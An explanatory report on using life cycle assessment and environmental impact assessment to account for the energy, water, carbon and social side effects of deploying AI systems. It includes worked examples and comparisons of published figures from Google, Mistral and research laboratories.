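# Using Life Cycle Assessment and Impact Assessment to Account for the Side Effects of AI Deployments

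## What are life cycle assessment, impact assessment and side effects?

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a standardised method for adding up the environmental burdens of a product or service over its whole life, from extracting raw materials to disposal. Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a legal procedure for predicting and publishing the environmental effects of a project before an authority approves it. Manufacturers use LCA to compare materials or designs, and planning authorities call for an EIA when someone proposes a motorway, a dam or a large data centre. Both methods help decision-makers account for consequences they might otherwise leave out.

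Deploying an AI system means putting it into use for a particular purpose and group of users. The deployment also uses electricity and hardware, and it may change how people work and deal with institutions. LCA and EIA are two possible starting points for listing such consequences systematically.

### Side effects, malfunctions and misuse

A side effect is a consequence of deploying an AI system that is not part of its intended function. It may be harmful or beneficial, and the people who deploy the system may or may not have foreseen it. Suppose a city's housing office puts a chatbot on its website to answer tenants' questions about rent and repairs. Answering those questions is the intended function, while the chatbot's electricity use and the loss of work for telephone staff are side effects. If the office also happens to learn from the chatbot's logs which buildings have the worst damp,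 that is a beneficial side effect.

A side effect differs from a malfunction, in which the chatbot fails at its job, for example by giving a tenant the wrong deadline. It also differs from misuse, in which someone uses the system to cause harm, such as a fraudster who has it draft convincing letters to tenants. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* lists the report's three classes as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last being broader harms to society from widespread deployment. Systemic risks overlap with side effects but are narrower, since they exclude benefits and the local consequences of a single deployment.

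The case for treating side effects separately is that a technology can do harm even when it works as designed and everyone uses it honestly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate this with Europe's railways before 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and helped bring about a war that few of them wanted. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, they contributed to the war without any accident or sabotage.

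Zwetsloot and Dafoe also show that calling an event an "accident" can lead people to stop tracing its causes too early. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The distinction between a malfunction and a side effect therefore depends partly on how far an assessor traces the causes. It is also less clear where errors are routine. One wrong rent figure from the housing chatbot is a malfunction, but the hours staff spend every week checking its answers are a lasting consequence of the deployment and therefore a side effect.

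AI safety researchers use the term "side effects" in a narrower sense. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) studies the undesired effects that an agent, a system which chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, causes in addition to the intended ones. For example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time drives fast through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian because its model of the world includes no penalty for splashing. A robot breaks a vase, which nobody can undo. Like the definition used for deployments, theirs leaves out system failures and deliberate attacks. But they count only harm that one machine causes in its surroundings, and they try to prevent it by changing the machine's model or goal. They don't consider the effects of manufacturing the car or of drawing passengers away from a bus route.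 Some of the properties they use to classify side effects also apply to deployments, including severity, reversibility and whether the system could do its job without causing the effect.

### The four phases of life cycle assessment

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for LCA in two standards, ISO 14040 for the principles and ISO 14044 for the detailed requirements. The current edition of ISO 14040 is *Environmental management* (2006), which ISO amended in 2020 and confirmed in 2022. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2023), a draft national standard, contains identical text. In that text, "product" includes services and software, so the term covers AI systems. The method has four phases, and a toy calculation for the housing chatbot, with invented figures, can illustrate each one.

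**Goal and scope.** The analyst states why the study exists, who will read it and whether its results will support a public comparison with a competing product. The analyst then chooses a functional unit, the quantity of service to which all burdens relate. In ISO's example, an analyst compares paper towels with a hot-air dryer by fixing a number of pairs of hands to dry, then working out how much paper or hot air that takes. For the chatbot, a suitable functional unit is a thousand questions answered to a stated quality. The unit needs to specify quality because a smaller model might use a tenth of the electricity but leave half of the tenants still needing to phone. The analyst also draws the system boundary, which determines which processes the study counts.

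In the **inventory** phase, the analyst collects data on what flows into and out of each process inside the boundary, and scales the data to the functional unit. Suppose a thousand answers need 2 kWh of electricity, and power stations emit 400 g of carbon dioxide per kWh. The electricity then accounts for 0.8 kg of carbon dioxide. Manufacturing the server released another 1,500 kg. If the server will answer a million questions before the operator scraps it, a thousand answers should be assigned one thousandth of that amount, or 1.5 kg. Dividing a shared environmental burden in this way is called allocation. The total for a thousand answers is 2.3 kg.

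**Impact assessment.** An inventory of a real product may contain many substances, which the analyst cannot simply add together. The analyst therefore assigns each flow to one or more impact categories, such as climate change or human toxicity, and multiplies it by a characterisation factor to convert it into the category's common unit. Suppose the supply chain of the thousand answers also leaks 10 g of methane. Over a hundred years, a kilogram of methane warms the climate roughly 30 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, so its factor is about 30 and the 10 g count as 0.3 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent.

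| Item, per thousand answers | Amount emitted | Factor | Climate impact (kg CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2 kWh | 0.8 kg CO2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One thousandth of a server | 1.5 kg CO2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Leaked methane | 0.01 kg methane | 30 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.6 |

The factor depends on the time period chosen. Over twenty years, methane's factor is roughly 80, so the same leak counts as 0.8 kg of CO2 equivalent. Physics can be used to calculate the factor for either period, but not to decide which period a decision-maker ought to care about. Comparing results across categories is even harder. The ISO text states that there is no scientific basis for merging the results into one overall score, because the weights express values.

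**Interpretation.** In the last phase, the analyst checks whether the data are complete and consistent, and tests how far the conclusions depend on the assumptions. In the toy example, leaving methane aside, if the server answers two million questions instead of one million, its share falls to 0.75 kg and the total to 1.55 kg. If it still answers one million but the carbon content of the electricity falls by nine tenths, the total is 1.58 kg. Under these assumptions, doubling the use of the hardware reduces the total about as much as switching to almost clean electricity. An analyst who counted only electricity would have missed this. After such results, analysts often return to an earlier phase to redraw the boundary or look for better data.

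### The steps of environmental impact assessment

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) starts from a proposal instead of a product. The International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body, defines it in *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice* as a process of finding, predicting, judging and reducing the physical, biological and social effects of a development before anyone commits to it. National procedures vary, but most share six steps.

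The procedure begins with screening, in which an authority decides whether the proposal needs an EIA. In Scotland, for example, developers have proposed more than 20 large data centres, according to Euronews' *Scotland puts brakes on hyperscale AI data centre boom* (2026). The Scottish Government issued a planning direction on data centres in September 2026. According to the Scottish Environment Protection Agency's *Data centres in Scotland*, an EIA is now compulsory for applications above 50 MW of power capacity that also fit the direction's descriptions of industrial estate or urban development. Below 50 MW, the authority still decides case by case. DPEA's *EIA-250-002 (Environmental Impact Assessment)* (2026), a record from the Scottish planning appeals office, documents one such decision, made on 17 August 2026, that a proposed data centre campus near Auchtertool in Fife needs an EIA.

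Scoping comes next. The assessors identify the impacts that are likely to matter and describe the alternatives to the project. In the version that the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) teaches, they also consult the people the project would affect. The assessors then predict the impacts. For a data centre, the possible impacts in SEPA's guide include exhaust from back-up generators, water use for cooling, heat in the discharged water, and refrigerant gases. The next step, mitigation, is to look for ways to avoid, reduce or offset the harm. The assessors must then judge how important the remaining harm is and whether it is acceptable.

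The developer sets all this out in a report. After reviewing it, the authority may approve the project, attach conditions or refuse. In IAIA's flowchart, a refused developer can redesign the project and submit it again. The final step is monitoring, in which someone checks that the developer keeps to the conditions and that the mitigation works, and passes the lessons on to later assessments.

Each step depends on the others, and a gap between two of them can undo a decision, as happened with a data centre in Buckinghamshire, England. The government approved the scheme on appeal in April 2025 without a full EIA. *Data centres is there still a green light for new proposals*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes what followed. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the approval over the scheme's use of energy and water. In January 2026 the responsible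 minister conceded a "serious logical error". Officials had decided the project did not need an EIA because of mitigation measures, but the consent did not oblige the developer to carry them out.

### Where the two methods look

LCA covers a product's whole supply chain. A study of the thousand answers may include a mine on one continent, a chip factory on another and a scrapyard on a third. An EIA of the data centre examines one project in one place, and can cover local effects that LCA cannot. For example, under the conditions SEPA describes, an operator that draws cooling water from a Scottish river must cut back when the river runs low. A basic LCA inventory adds up the litres without recording where or when they were taken. ISO's drafters acknowledge that this loss of place and time creates uncertainty, so they describe the results as potential impacts per functional unit, which predict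 neither actual damage nor the crossing of a safety threshold.

The two methods also differ in legal force. ISO 14040 is explicitly not intended for contractual or regulatory purposes, and a company that commissions an LCA need not act on it. An EIA precedes a permit decision, in which the authority can refuse consent. The Buckinghamshire case suggests that opponents can go to court if the authority grants consent based on a faulty assessment.

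Neither LCA nor EIA suits the housing chatbot well. LCA is the natural tool for studying its long supply chain. Its effects on tenants and staff are concentrated in one city, as an EIA would expect to cover, but the office doesn't need planning permission to deploy it. Practitioners have adapted both methods to such cases. Social life cycle assessment extends LCA to effects on workers, users, communities and society, and algorithmic impact assessment examines automated systems and their effects on people before the systems are used.

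### Three orders of effect

How much either method can cover depends on the kind of effect. *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues, 2021) sorts effects into three orders, as researchers had already done for digital technology in general. First-order effects, the only ones in the toy calculation, come from making, running and disposing of the equipment. Second-order effects are changes in the activity where people use the system, and third-order effects are wider changes in society and the economy.

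Their main illustration is a "smart" building, in which AI controls the heating. To capture the first two orders together, Ligozat and colleagues compare two complete life cycle assessments:

Δ = LCA(building with AI) − LCA(building without AI)

The assessment with AI includes the sensors and servers. Δ is the result with AI minus the result without it, calculated separately for each impact category, so a smart building can do better than an ordinary one on climate but worse on metal depletion. Suppose the functional unit is one square metre heated to 20°C for a year, and this causes 20 kg of carbon dioxide emissions in the ordinary building. In the smart building, heating causes 17 kg and the equipment adds 1 kg, so the difference is 18 − 20 = −2 kg, a saving. The owner bought the system to reduce heating, so that reduction is the intended function, and the 1 kg from the equipment is a side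 effect.

People rarely do even this partial accounting. Ligozat and colleagues reviewed papers on machine learning for climate purposes, drawn from the references of a widely read survey. About half contained no environmental evaluation, and none counted the impacts of the AI service itself.

The subtraction leaves out third-order effects. Tenants whose heating bills fall may turn the thermostat up, or spend the money on a flight. This is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to extra consumption that cancels part or all of the saving. The functional unit makes it hard to see, because both assessments assume a room held at 20°C even if the tenant now heats it to 22°C. Ligozat and colleagues say their method does not cover such effects, and they warn that its results show only a technical potential, with all else equal. For large-scale deployment, they recommend moving from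 attributional LCA, which gives a product its share of existing burdens, to the much more complex consequential LCA, which estimates how a decision changes total burdens.

The same orders apply to effects unrelated to emissions. For the housing office, a shift in staff time from answering calls to checking the chatbot is a second-order effect. If offices across the country close their counters because chatbots have become normal, and tenants without internet access can no longer get help, that is a third-order effect. Most of the harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural, such as the displacement of workers, the growth of monopolies and the erosion of privacy, are also third-order effects.

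ISO standards put social and economic aspects outside the usual scope of LCA but allow its approach to be applied to them, and IAIA has counted social effects within EIA since the 1990s. In practice, social effects are harder to assess. A gram of methane has much the same effect on the climate wherever it escapes, so every study can use the same factor for it, but the harm from closing a service counter varies from town to town and depends partly on what other offices do. It is therefore an open question whether tools built for physical flows and construction projects can handle second- and third-order effects.

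## Which parts of an AI system's supply chain and operation should be counted?

First-order effects, which come from the equipment itself, are the easiest effects of a deployment to measure, but the choice of system boundary can still change the result several times over. In August 2025, Google published measurements of the electricity used by its AI assistant, Gemini, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. A narrower method, close to the one used in earlier studies, gave 0.10 Wh for the same service.

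| Electricity per median prompt (Wh) | Narrower method | Wider method |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | not counted | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | not counted | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | not counted | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The wider method counts the ordinary processors that feed the AI chips, the machines that Google keeps idle in case of a surge or a breakdown, and the cooling. All of these belong in an inventory, because Gemini could not answer reliably without them. Including them accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the gap between the two figures. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the narrower figure comes from the most efficient tenth of data centres, where the chips themselves use 0.10 Wh rather than 0.14 Wh.

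Even the wider method omits much of the life cycle. Elsworth and colleagues left out model training, data storage, networks outside Google's data centres and users' devices, the last two because Google does not control them. That is sensible for a company looking for savings it can make itself, but an LCA is supposed to include what the service needs, whoever owns it. A tenant who spends two minutes reading the housing chatbot's answer on a phone that draws 3 W uses 0.1 Wh, almost half of what Google measured for a prompt. Manufacturing the phone also has an environmental impact. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, cite an estimate that users' devices caused about 79% of digital greenhouse gas emissions in France in 2020, against 16% for data centres and 5% for networks. Most tenants would own a phone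 anyway, so only a small share of its manufacturing impact should be attributed to the chatbot.

An analyst also cannot multiply 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts to get Gemini's total, because that figure is a median. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. A few long or inefficiently served prompts use far more. If nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth uses 5 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh, but the mean, which determines the total, is 0.68 Wh.

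### Comparing Google's and Mistral's figures

A month before Google's paper appeared, the French developer Mistral AI released results from an LCA of its model Mistral Large 2. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 45 mL of water and 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token answer from the company's assistant, Le Chat (a token is a word or part of a word). Google's figures for the median prompt are 0.26 mL and 0.03 g. At face value, an answer from Mistral uses more than 170 times as much water and causes about 35 times the emissions.

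Part of the difference in the water figures comes from what they include. Google counts only the fresh water that its data centres consume on site, about 1.15 litres per kWh. Power stations also evaporate water, and chip factories use very pure water. Mistral's LCA is meant to cover upstream uses like these. *Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) lists off-site water as one reason why estimates for language models differ by orders of magnitude.

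The carbon figures differ partly because the two companies account for electricity in different ways. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid where the data centre stands. Market-based accounting gives the company credit for the carbon-free electricity it has bought, even if its servers draw on a gas-fired grid at the time. Google's location-based average for 2024 was 345 g per kWh. Its purchases lowered this to a market-based figure of 94 g, which Elsworth and colleagues used. Mistral used the location-based method. Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out Mistral's assessment, argues in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that the current rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. A contract that pays for a new wind farm does reduce emissions, but one that buys green certificates from an existing dam may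 change nothing. The location-based method gives the company no credit even for the wind farm.

The calculation below estimates how much of the gap these two choices explain. For off-site water, it uses 1.29 litres per kWh, the factor that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) applied to a data centre in Texas.

| | Emissions (g CO2 equivalent) | Water (mL) |
|---|---|---|
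| Google, as published | 0.033 | 0.26 |
| Google, with location-based electricity and off-site water | 0.093 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, 400-token answer | 1.14 | 45 |

The adjustments reduce the gap in emissions from about 35 times to 12, and the gap in water from about 170 times to 80. Hardware manufacture explains some of the remaining gap. Google's carbon figure already includes 0.010 g, mostly for making its chips and memory, but its water figure includes nothing for manufacture. The model and the task also differ. Mistral AI found that the impact of generating the same number of tokens rises roughly in proportion to a model's size, and Google's median prompt may well go to a small, efficient model and get a short answer. Without a breakdown of Mistral's 45 mL and the length of Google's median answer, an outsider cannot work out how much each difference contributes, so the two figures are of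 little use for judging which company runs the cleaner service.

### Dividing training and hardware among answers

Google's figures leave out training, and Mistral reports it separately from the burden of an answer. To combine them, an analyst needs an allocation rule. Fernandez and colleagues propose this formula for the cost of one functional unit, where the cost may be energy, carbon or another burden:

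C = C(inference) + (t / L) × C(hardware) + [C(experiments) + C(training)] / N

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Here, t is the time an answer occupies the hardware, L is the hardware's working life, and N is the number of answers the model will produce before its developer retires it.

The middle term assigns each answer a share of the emissions from making the hardware, based on how long the answer uses it. According to Nvidia, manufacturing one of its H100 AI chips emits about 164 kg of CO2 equivalent. If the chip lasts four years, an answer that uses it for two seconds would be assigned about 0.003 g. If the chip is idle half of the time, the analyst also has to decide how to allocate the emissions for the idle hours. Assigning them to the answers doubles each answer's share. Fernandez and colleagues call the choice of allocation rule for hardware an open research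 problem.

Training is the most sensitive part of the formula. Suppose experiments and training emitted 10,000 tonnes, or ten billion grams. Spread over ten billion answers, this adds 1 g to each, about thirty times Google's published figure for a prompt. Over a trillion answers, it adds 0.01 g, a third of that figure. Nobody knows N when the model is new, so an assessment made before deployment must rely on a forecast of the model's popularity. In an example based on OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, Fernandez and colleagues found that the footprint per answer depended heavily on lifetime use until the model had answered tens of billions of requests.

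The scale is similar in Mistral's data. Mistral reports a footprint of 20,400 tonnes for training Mistral Large 2 and 1.14 g for each answer, so about 18 billion answers would equal the footprint of training. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Mistral describes the 20,400 tonnes as the impact "after 18 months of usage", which could mean that some of the total came from answering users.

Allocation is also difficult when several models share a base. The Allen Institute for AI built two versions of its open model Olmo 3 32B, one that follows instructions directly and one that reasons at length first. Morrison and colleagues found that post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, took 17 times as much energy for the reasoning version. Post-training emitted 33 tonnes for the reasoning version and 2 tonnes for the other, but the final training of their shared base emitted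 503 tonnes. If each version is assigned half of the base's emissions, the reasoning version's total is only 12% higher. Dividing the base's emissions by use would give a different split, but no one can count the uses of an open model that anyone can download.

When a housing office chooses among existing models, the training emissions have already happened. An attributional LCA still assigns the chatbot a share of them. A consequential LCA would include training only to the extent that the office's business leads a developer to train more models, which for a single city is probably very little. Both methods are legitimate, but they answer different questions, and adding their results together would count the same emissions twice.

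### What published assessments leave out

Researchers have studied some stages of the life cycle much more than others. *From Cradle to Cloud* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) reviewed 61 works published between 2019 and 2025 and recorded which of eight stages each one covered. A work could count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works covering it |
|---|---|
| Inference | 36 |
| Final training | 31 |
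| Construction and running of data centres | 25 |
| Hardware manufacture | 20 |
| Experiments before the final training | 8 |
| Disposal | 8 |
| Data preparation | 5 |
| Post-training | 0 |

The counts overstate how well some stages are covered. Most of the 25 works on data centres include buildings only as a percentage added to the computers' electricity, and leave out the concrete and steel. The zero for post-training means none of the works treated it as a separate stage, although some may have included it under "training".

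Morrison and colleagues have since filled part of this gap with their study of the Olmo 3 family. They estimate that developing the models emitted 4,251 tonnes, including 647 from the final training runs and 2,757 from the trial runs, failures and comparisons that led to the final design. This experimental work took 82% of the computing time, so a report on the final runs alone would understate the total about fivefold. They also cite an analysis of company finances which suggests that final runs take only 10–23% of spending on research computing at three large AI companies.

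The share can be smaller still. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses internal logs from Kyutai, a French laboratory that built a speech model called Moshi. The logs covered 3,534 training runs, and Kyutai added totals for the text model Moshi is based on. The project used about 3 million chip-hours and emitted 319 tonnes. The final training took less than 4% of the computing. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and the remaining 11% went to safety analyses and ablation studies, in which researchers remove one feature at a time to see whether it matters.

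The evidence does not support using a standard factor to estimate an AI model's total emissions from those of its final training run. López-Rauhut and colleagues compare their result with earlier studies, in which the final training made up 31% of the computing for a model called BLOOM and about two thirds of the impact of an earlier OLMo family. The implied multiplier ranges from about 1.5 to more than 25. Some of this range reflects the researchers' access to data, since Kyutai was a new laboratory and its logs went back to the beginning. Novelty also matters. The total for Moshi's text model, which followed a well-known recipe, was about 6.5 times its final run, compared with about 40 times for the main speech model, which had no existing recipe.

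Emissions from data preparation vary just as much. For Olmo 3, generating large amounts of synthetic training text on a supercomputer caused 675 tonnes of emissions, slightly more than all of the final training runs. For Lucie 7B, an open French model, converting the training text into tokens emitted about 15 kg. The number of studies that cover a stage is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters.

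The assessment of Lucie shows that hardware can make up a large share of a model's footprint. Léobet and colleagues put the emissions from training at 21.1 tonnes, including a share for the supercomputer, Jean Zay. Electricity made up 54% of the annual footprint of the part of the machine that trained Lucie. The other 46% came from manufacturing the hardware, with small additions for leaking refrigerant and emergency diesel. Hardware's share is this high because French electricity emits only about 22 g of carbon dioxide per kWh. If the same machine ran on the Texan electricity used for Olmo 3, which emits 332 g per kWh, hardware's share would fall to about 5%.

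The result also depends on how long the equipment is assumed to last. Léobet and colleagues spread the computers' footprint over ten years, because Jean Zay's operators use chips intensively for about six years and then move them to lighter work. López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed four years for similar chips. If Jean Zay's computers were also assumed to last four years and nothing else changed, the hardware's share would rise from 46% to 58% and training Lucie would total about 27 tonnes. Lucie's total also leaves out failed runs, so comparing it with Moshi's 319 tonnes would mostly show how much of each project the researchers counted.

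All three assessments suggest that counting only the water used at the data centre misses most of the consumption. Olmo 3's data centre recirculates its cooling water, so all of the water used in running it went to power generation. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that cooling Moshi's data centre used a negligible amount of water compared with generating its electricity. Lucie's published 76 cubic metres covers only on-site use, and power stations would add roughly 450 at the rate Léobet and colleagues quote for French electricity. Omitting power stations would also hide a trade-off between carbon and water. France and Sweden have low-carbon electricity thanks to nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which consume a lot of water, while Poland's coal and gas plants emit far more carbon but use less water.

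Jean Zay also supplies about 6,500 MWh of waste heat a year to a district heating network, enough for about 1,500 new homes. Léobet and colleagues leave this benefit out of the carbon total, as their accounting method requires. If the heat replaced gas boilers emitting 200 g per kWh, it would avoid about 1,300 tonnes of emissions a year, almost three times the emissions from all of the supercomputer's electricity. An analyst who subtracted that saving from the machine's total might report a negative footprint.

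### Where to stop tracing suppliers

Every supplier has its own suppliers. A chip factory needs machine tools, whose maker needs steel, software and insurance, and so on. Analysts therefore use a cut-off rule. Under the ISO standards, they may leave out inputs below a chosen share of the product's mass, energy or environmental significance. A rule based on mass would work badly for AI because the silicon in a server weighs very little, but López-Rauhut and colleagues found that processors and memory cause most of the carbon emissions from making the server.

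Whatever the rule leaves out creates a truncation error. Suppose every euro of output in an economy causes 100 g of emissions at the producer and requires 50 cents' worth of supplies. The whole chain then emits 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200 g per euro. An analyst who counts the producer and two tiers of suppliers finds 175 g and misses an eighth of the total, while one who stops at the first tier finds 150 g and misses a quarter.

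Published estimates of the real error vary widely. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, warned that it differs by product but can be on the order of 50%. When later analysts corrected ecoinvent, a widely used commercial database, for the omissions they could readily identify, the climate results of its processes rose by only 7% at the median and 14% on average. They expected further corrections to raise the results more. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, point out that most methods measure the error against an artificial "complete" system, since nobody has a complete inventory. They also note that both missing data and cut-off rules cause truncation. A stricter cut-off threshold cannot add services that the database never covered.

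The main remedy comes from economics. National statistics offices publish input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other industry. If A is the table of purchases per unit of output, y the product bought and e the emissions per unit of each industry's output, the emissions of the entire supply chain are:

e(y + Ay + A²y + A³y + …) = e(I − A)⁻¹y

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The right-hand side adds up the endless series in one step, as the 200 g did in the toy economy, so it includes every tier. But the method treats everything an industry sells as identical. Hybrid LCA combines detailed process data for the most important stages with input-output data for the rest. Hagenaars, Heijungs and colleagues reviewed 114 such studies in *Hybrid LCA for sustainable transitions*.

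Critics object that hybrid LCA may replace one error with another. Yang and colleagues (2017) used a five-sector model economy to compare the truncation error of ordinary LCA with the aggregation error that comes from lumping different products together. In *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, Pomponi and Lenzen gave the model more realistic links between industries and found that truncation was then the larger error. In *Uncertainty Implications of Hybrid Approach in LCA*, Perkins and Suh treat the issue as one of precision versus accuracy, because adding rough data may move an estimate closer to the truth while widening its range.

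Input-output data probably overstate the emissions from making AI chips, because most of a chip's price pays for design and profit, which cause few emissions. Suppose that the electronics industry emits 0.2 kg per dollar of sales on average, and that a chip costs $30,000. An input-output calculation would assign it 6,000 kg, compared with the 164 kg from Nvidia's own inventory. Nvidia's figure has a limited scope and is probably too low, but incomplete process data are still likely to be the better guide for chips. Input-output data make more sense for the buildings, maintenance and office services around them.

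### Dominant stages and secret data

Fernandez and colleagues argue for counting every stage, even when one causes most of the burden. They concede that measuring inference alone might be close enough for a very popular model, since inference accounts for about 60% of the electricity Google uses for AI and 70% of Meta's. Even so, that would leave out 30–40% of the electricity. For a research model that few people use, training and experiments dominate instead. They add that the initial burden stays significant until a model has answered billions of requests, and that new kinds of system may add new stages. The dominant stage can also change with the impact category. Lambert and Luccioni report that disposal usually causes only a few per cent of the climate impact of AI hardware but can matter much more for toxicity and the loss of metals, both of which are included in a 16-category assessment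 of Nvidia's A100 chip.

Others would assess the data centre instead of the model, because the building and its machines consume the resources. Fernandez and colleagues answer that a data centre's total helps the people who build it but does not show a model's users their own share. This is decisive for the housing office, because it can choose a smaller model or decline to use one but has no say over where the servers stand.

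The more serious objection is that developers rarely disclose how many answers a model gives, how many chips serve it or how many experiments came before it. Fernandez and colleagues reply that analysts in every industry fill such gaps with averages and secondary sources, and that disclosure is improving. Nvidia has published footprints for some of its hardware, and the European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to report technical details to the authorities by 2027. In the formula, an average is a reasonable substitute for the carbon content of a grid, but a poor one for the lifetime number of answers or the ratio of experiments to final training, which has ranged from about one half to more than twenty.

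Electricity per answer is easier to estimate from outside. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how its models compare in energy use. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released a method called CLEER to estimate the energy use of the models that most people use. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, whose electricity use it could measure directly. It then matched each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it and inferred its energy use from theirs. For the same task, the choice of model changed the estimate more than thirtyfold. The cheaper model used more energy in about one in five comparisons, so price was an unreliable guide to energy use.

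These estimates have a fairly wide boundary. According to the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, they include idle capacity, cooling and the manufacture of hardware and buildings, but not yet water. The dashboard's default setting assumes that gas generators at the data centre supply the power, at 640 g per kWh. At Google's market-based figure of 94 g, the emissions from electricity would fall to about a seventh. Users can change the setting, but any default figure quoted from the dashboard depends on this assumption.

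CLEER cannot serve as an independent check on Google. Google runs Gemini on chips of its own design, which outsiders cannot readily measure, so the estimates for Gemini start from Google's published figure. For the other closed models, the method assumes that models with similar performance use similar amounts of energy. Boris Gamazaychikov, chief executive of the company that produces the estimates, told Heatmap News that developers who think they are wrong are welcome to prove it with data.

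One of CLEER's results seems to conflict with Google's. The Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, whereas Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. Both may be right, because CLEER gives every model the same number of tokens to process, while Google's median falls whenever the company moves typical prompts to a smaller model or gets more work out of its machines. Because of rebound effects, lower energy use per prompt does not guarantee lower total energy use.

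Agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use other software along the way, need even more energy. In CLEER's estimates, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one used more than 100 times as much. Parolari (2026), in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*, describes a study from KAIST, a South Korean university, in which some agent queries used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot's. One reason is that chips stay switched on while the agent waits for another program to respond. An inventory that counted only the chips' active time would leave out the energy they use while waiting.

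These ratios compare sessions, but an agent session usually gets more done than a chatbot session. If the housing office replaced its chatbot with an agent that also booked the repair, a thousand completed repair requests would be a better functional unit than a thousand answered questions. The chatbot's total would then have to include the phone calls and staff time needed to complete those requests.

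## How can effects that work through markets and behaviour be counted?

The effects of switching on the housing office's chatbot depend on how tenants, staff, power companies and chip buyers respond. Even a full count of the electricity, hardware and training behind the chatbot's answers would leave out these responses. Attributional LCA also omits them because it gives a product its share of existing burdens, while consequential LCA tries to include them by estimating how a decision changes total burdens.

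### Shares of a burden and changes in it

In the toy calculation for the chatbot, a thousand answers caused 0.8 kg of carbon dioxide from electricity and were assigned another 1.5 kg as their share of a server. Both figures are attributional, because they use the grid's average emissions and divide up a server that already exists. To get a consequential figure, the analyst must find out which power station will supply the extra 2 kWh. If it is a gas plant emitting 450 g per kWh, the electricity counts for 0.9 kg. If the server has been half idle, nobody will build another one because of the chatbot, and the 1.5 kg falls to zero. The analyst then subtracts the emissions from whatever the office's telephone line no longer uses.

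One of the two kinds of figure can show a saving where the other shows an increase. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites a study by Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) in which AI systems emitted 130 to 1,500 times less CO2 equivalent per page of text than human writers. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated the human figure by assigning each page a share of a person's whole annual footprint, based on the time spent writing. This allocation rule is defensible, but a writer who loses a commission to a chatbot still eats and heats a home, so most of the apparent saving never happens, and the chatbot adds its own emissions. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out displaced work and rebound effects.

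An advantage of attributional LCA is that the footprints would sum to the world's total emissions if analysts divided every burden in the economy among products without gaps or overlaps. This makes the method suitable for company accounts and for finding the worst stage in a supply chain. *Coupling attributional and consequential LCA* cites Tillman's 2000 argument that attributional studies help to identify possible improvements, and that it is often hard to work out which systems a decision will change. But according to GHG Management Institute's *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (2021), practitioners often assume that attributional methods are the only kind, and use them for questions that need a different method.

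Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013), in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits*, say that this practice misleads policymakers. When analysts reported that a biofuel had, say, a 20% smaller footprint than petrol, readers concluded that adopting it would cut emissions by 20%. The article prompted many replies.

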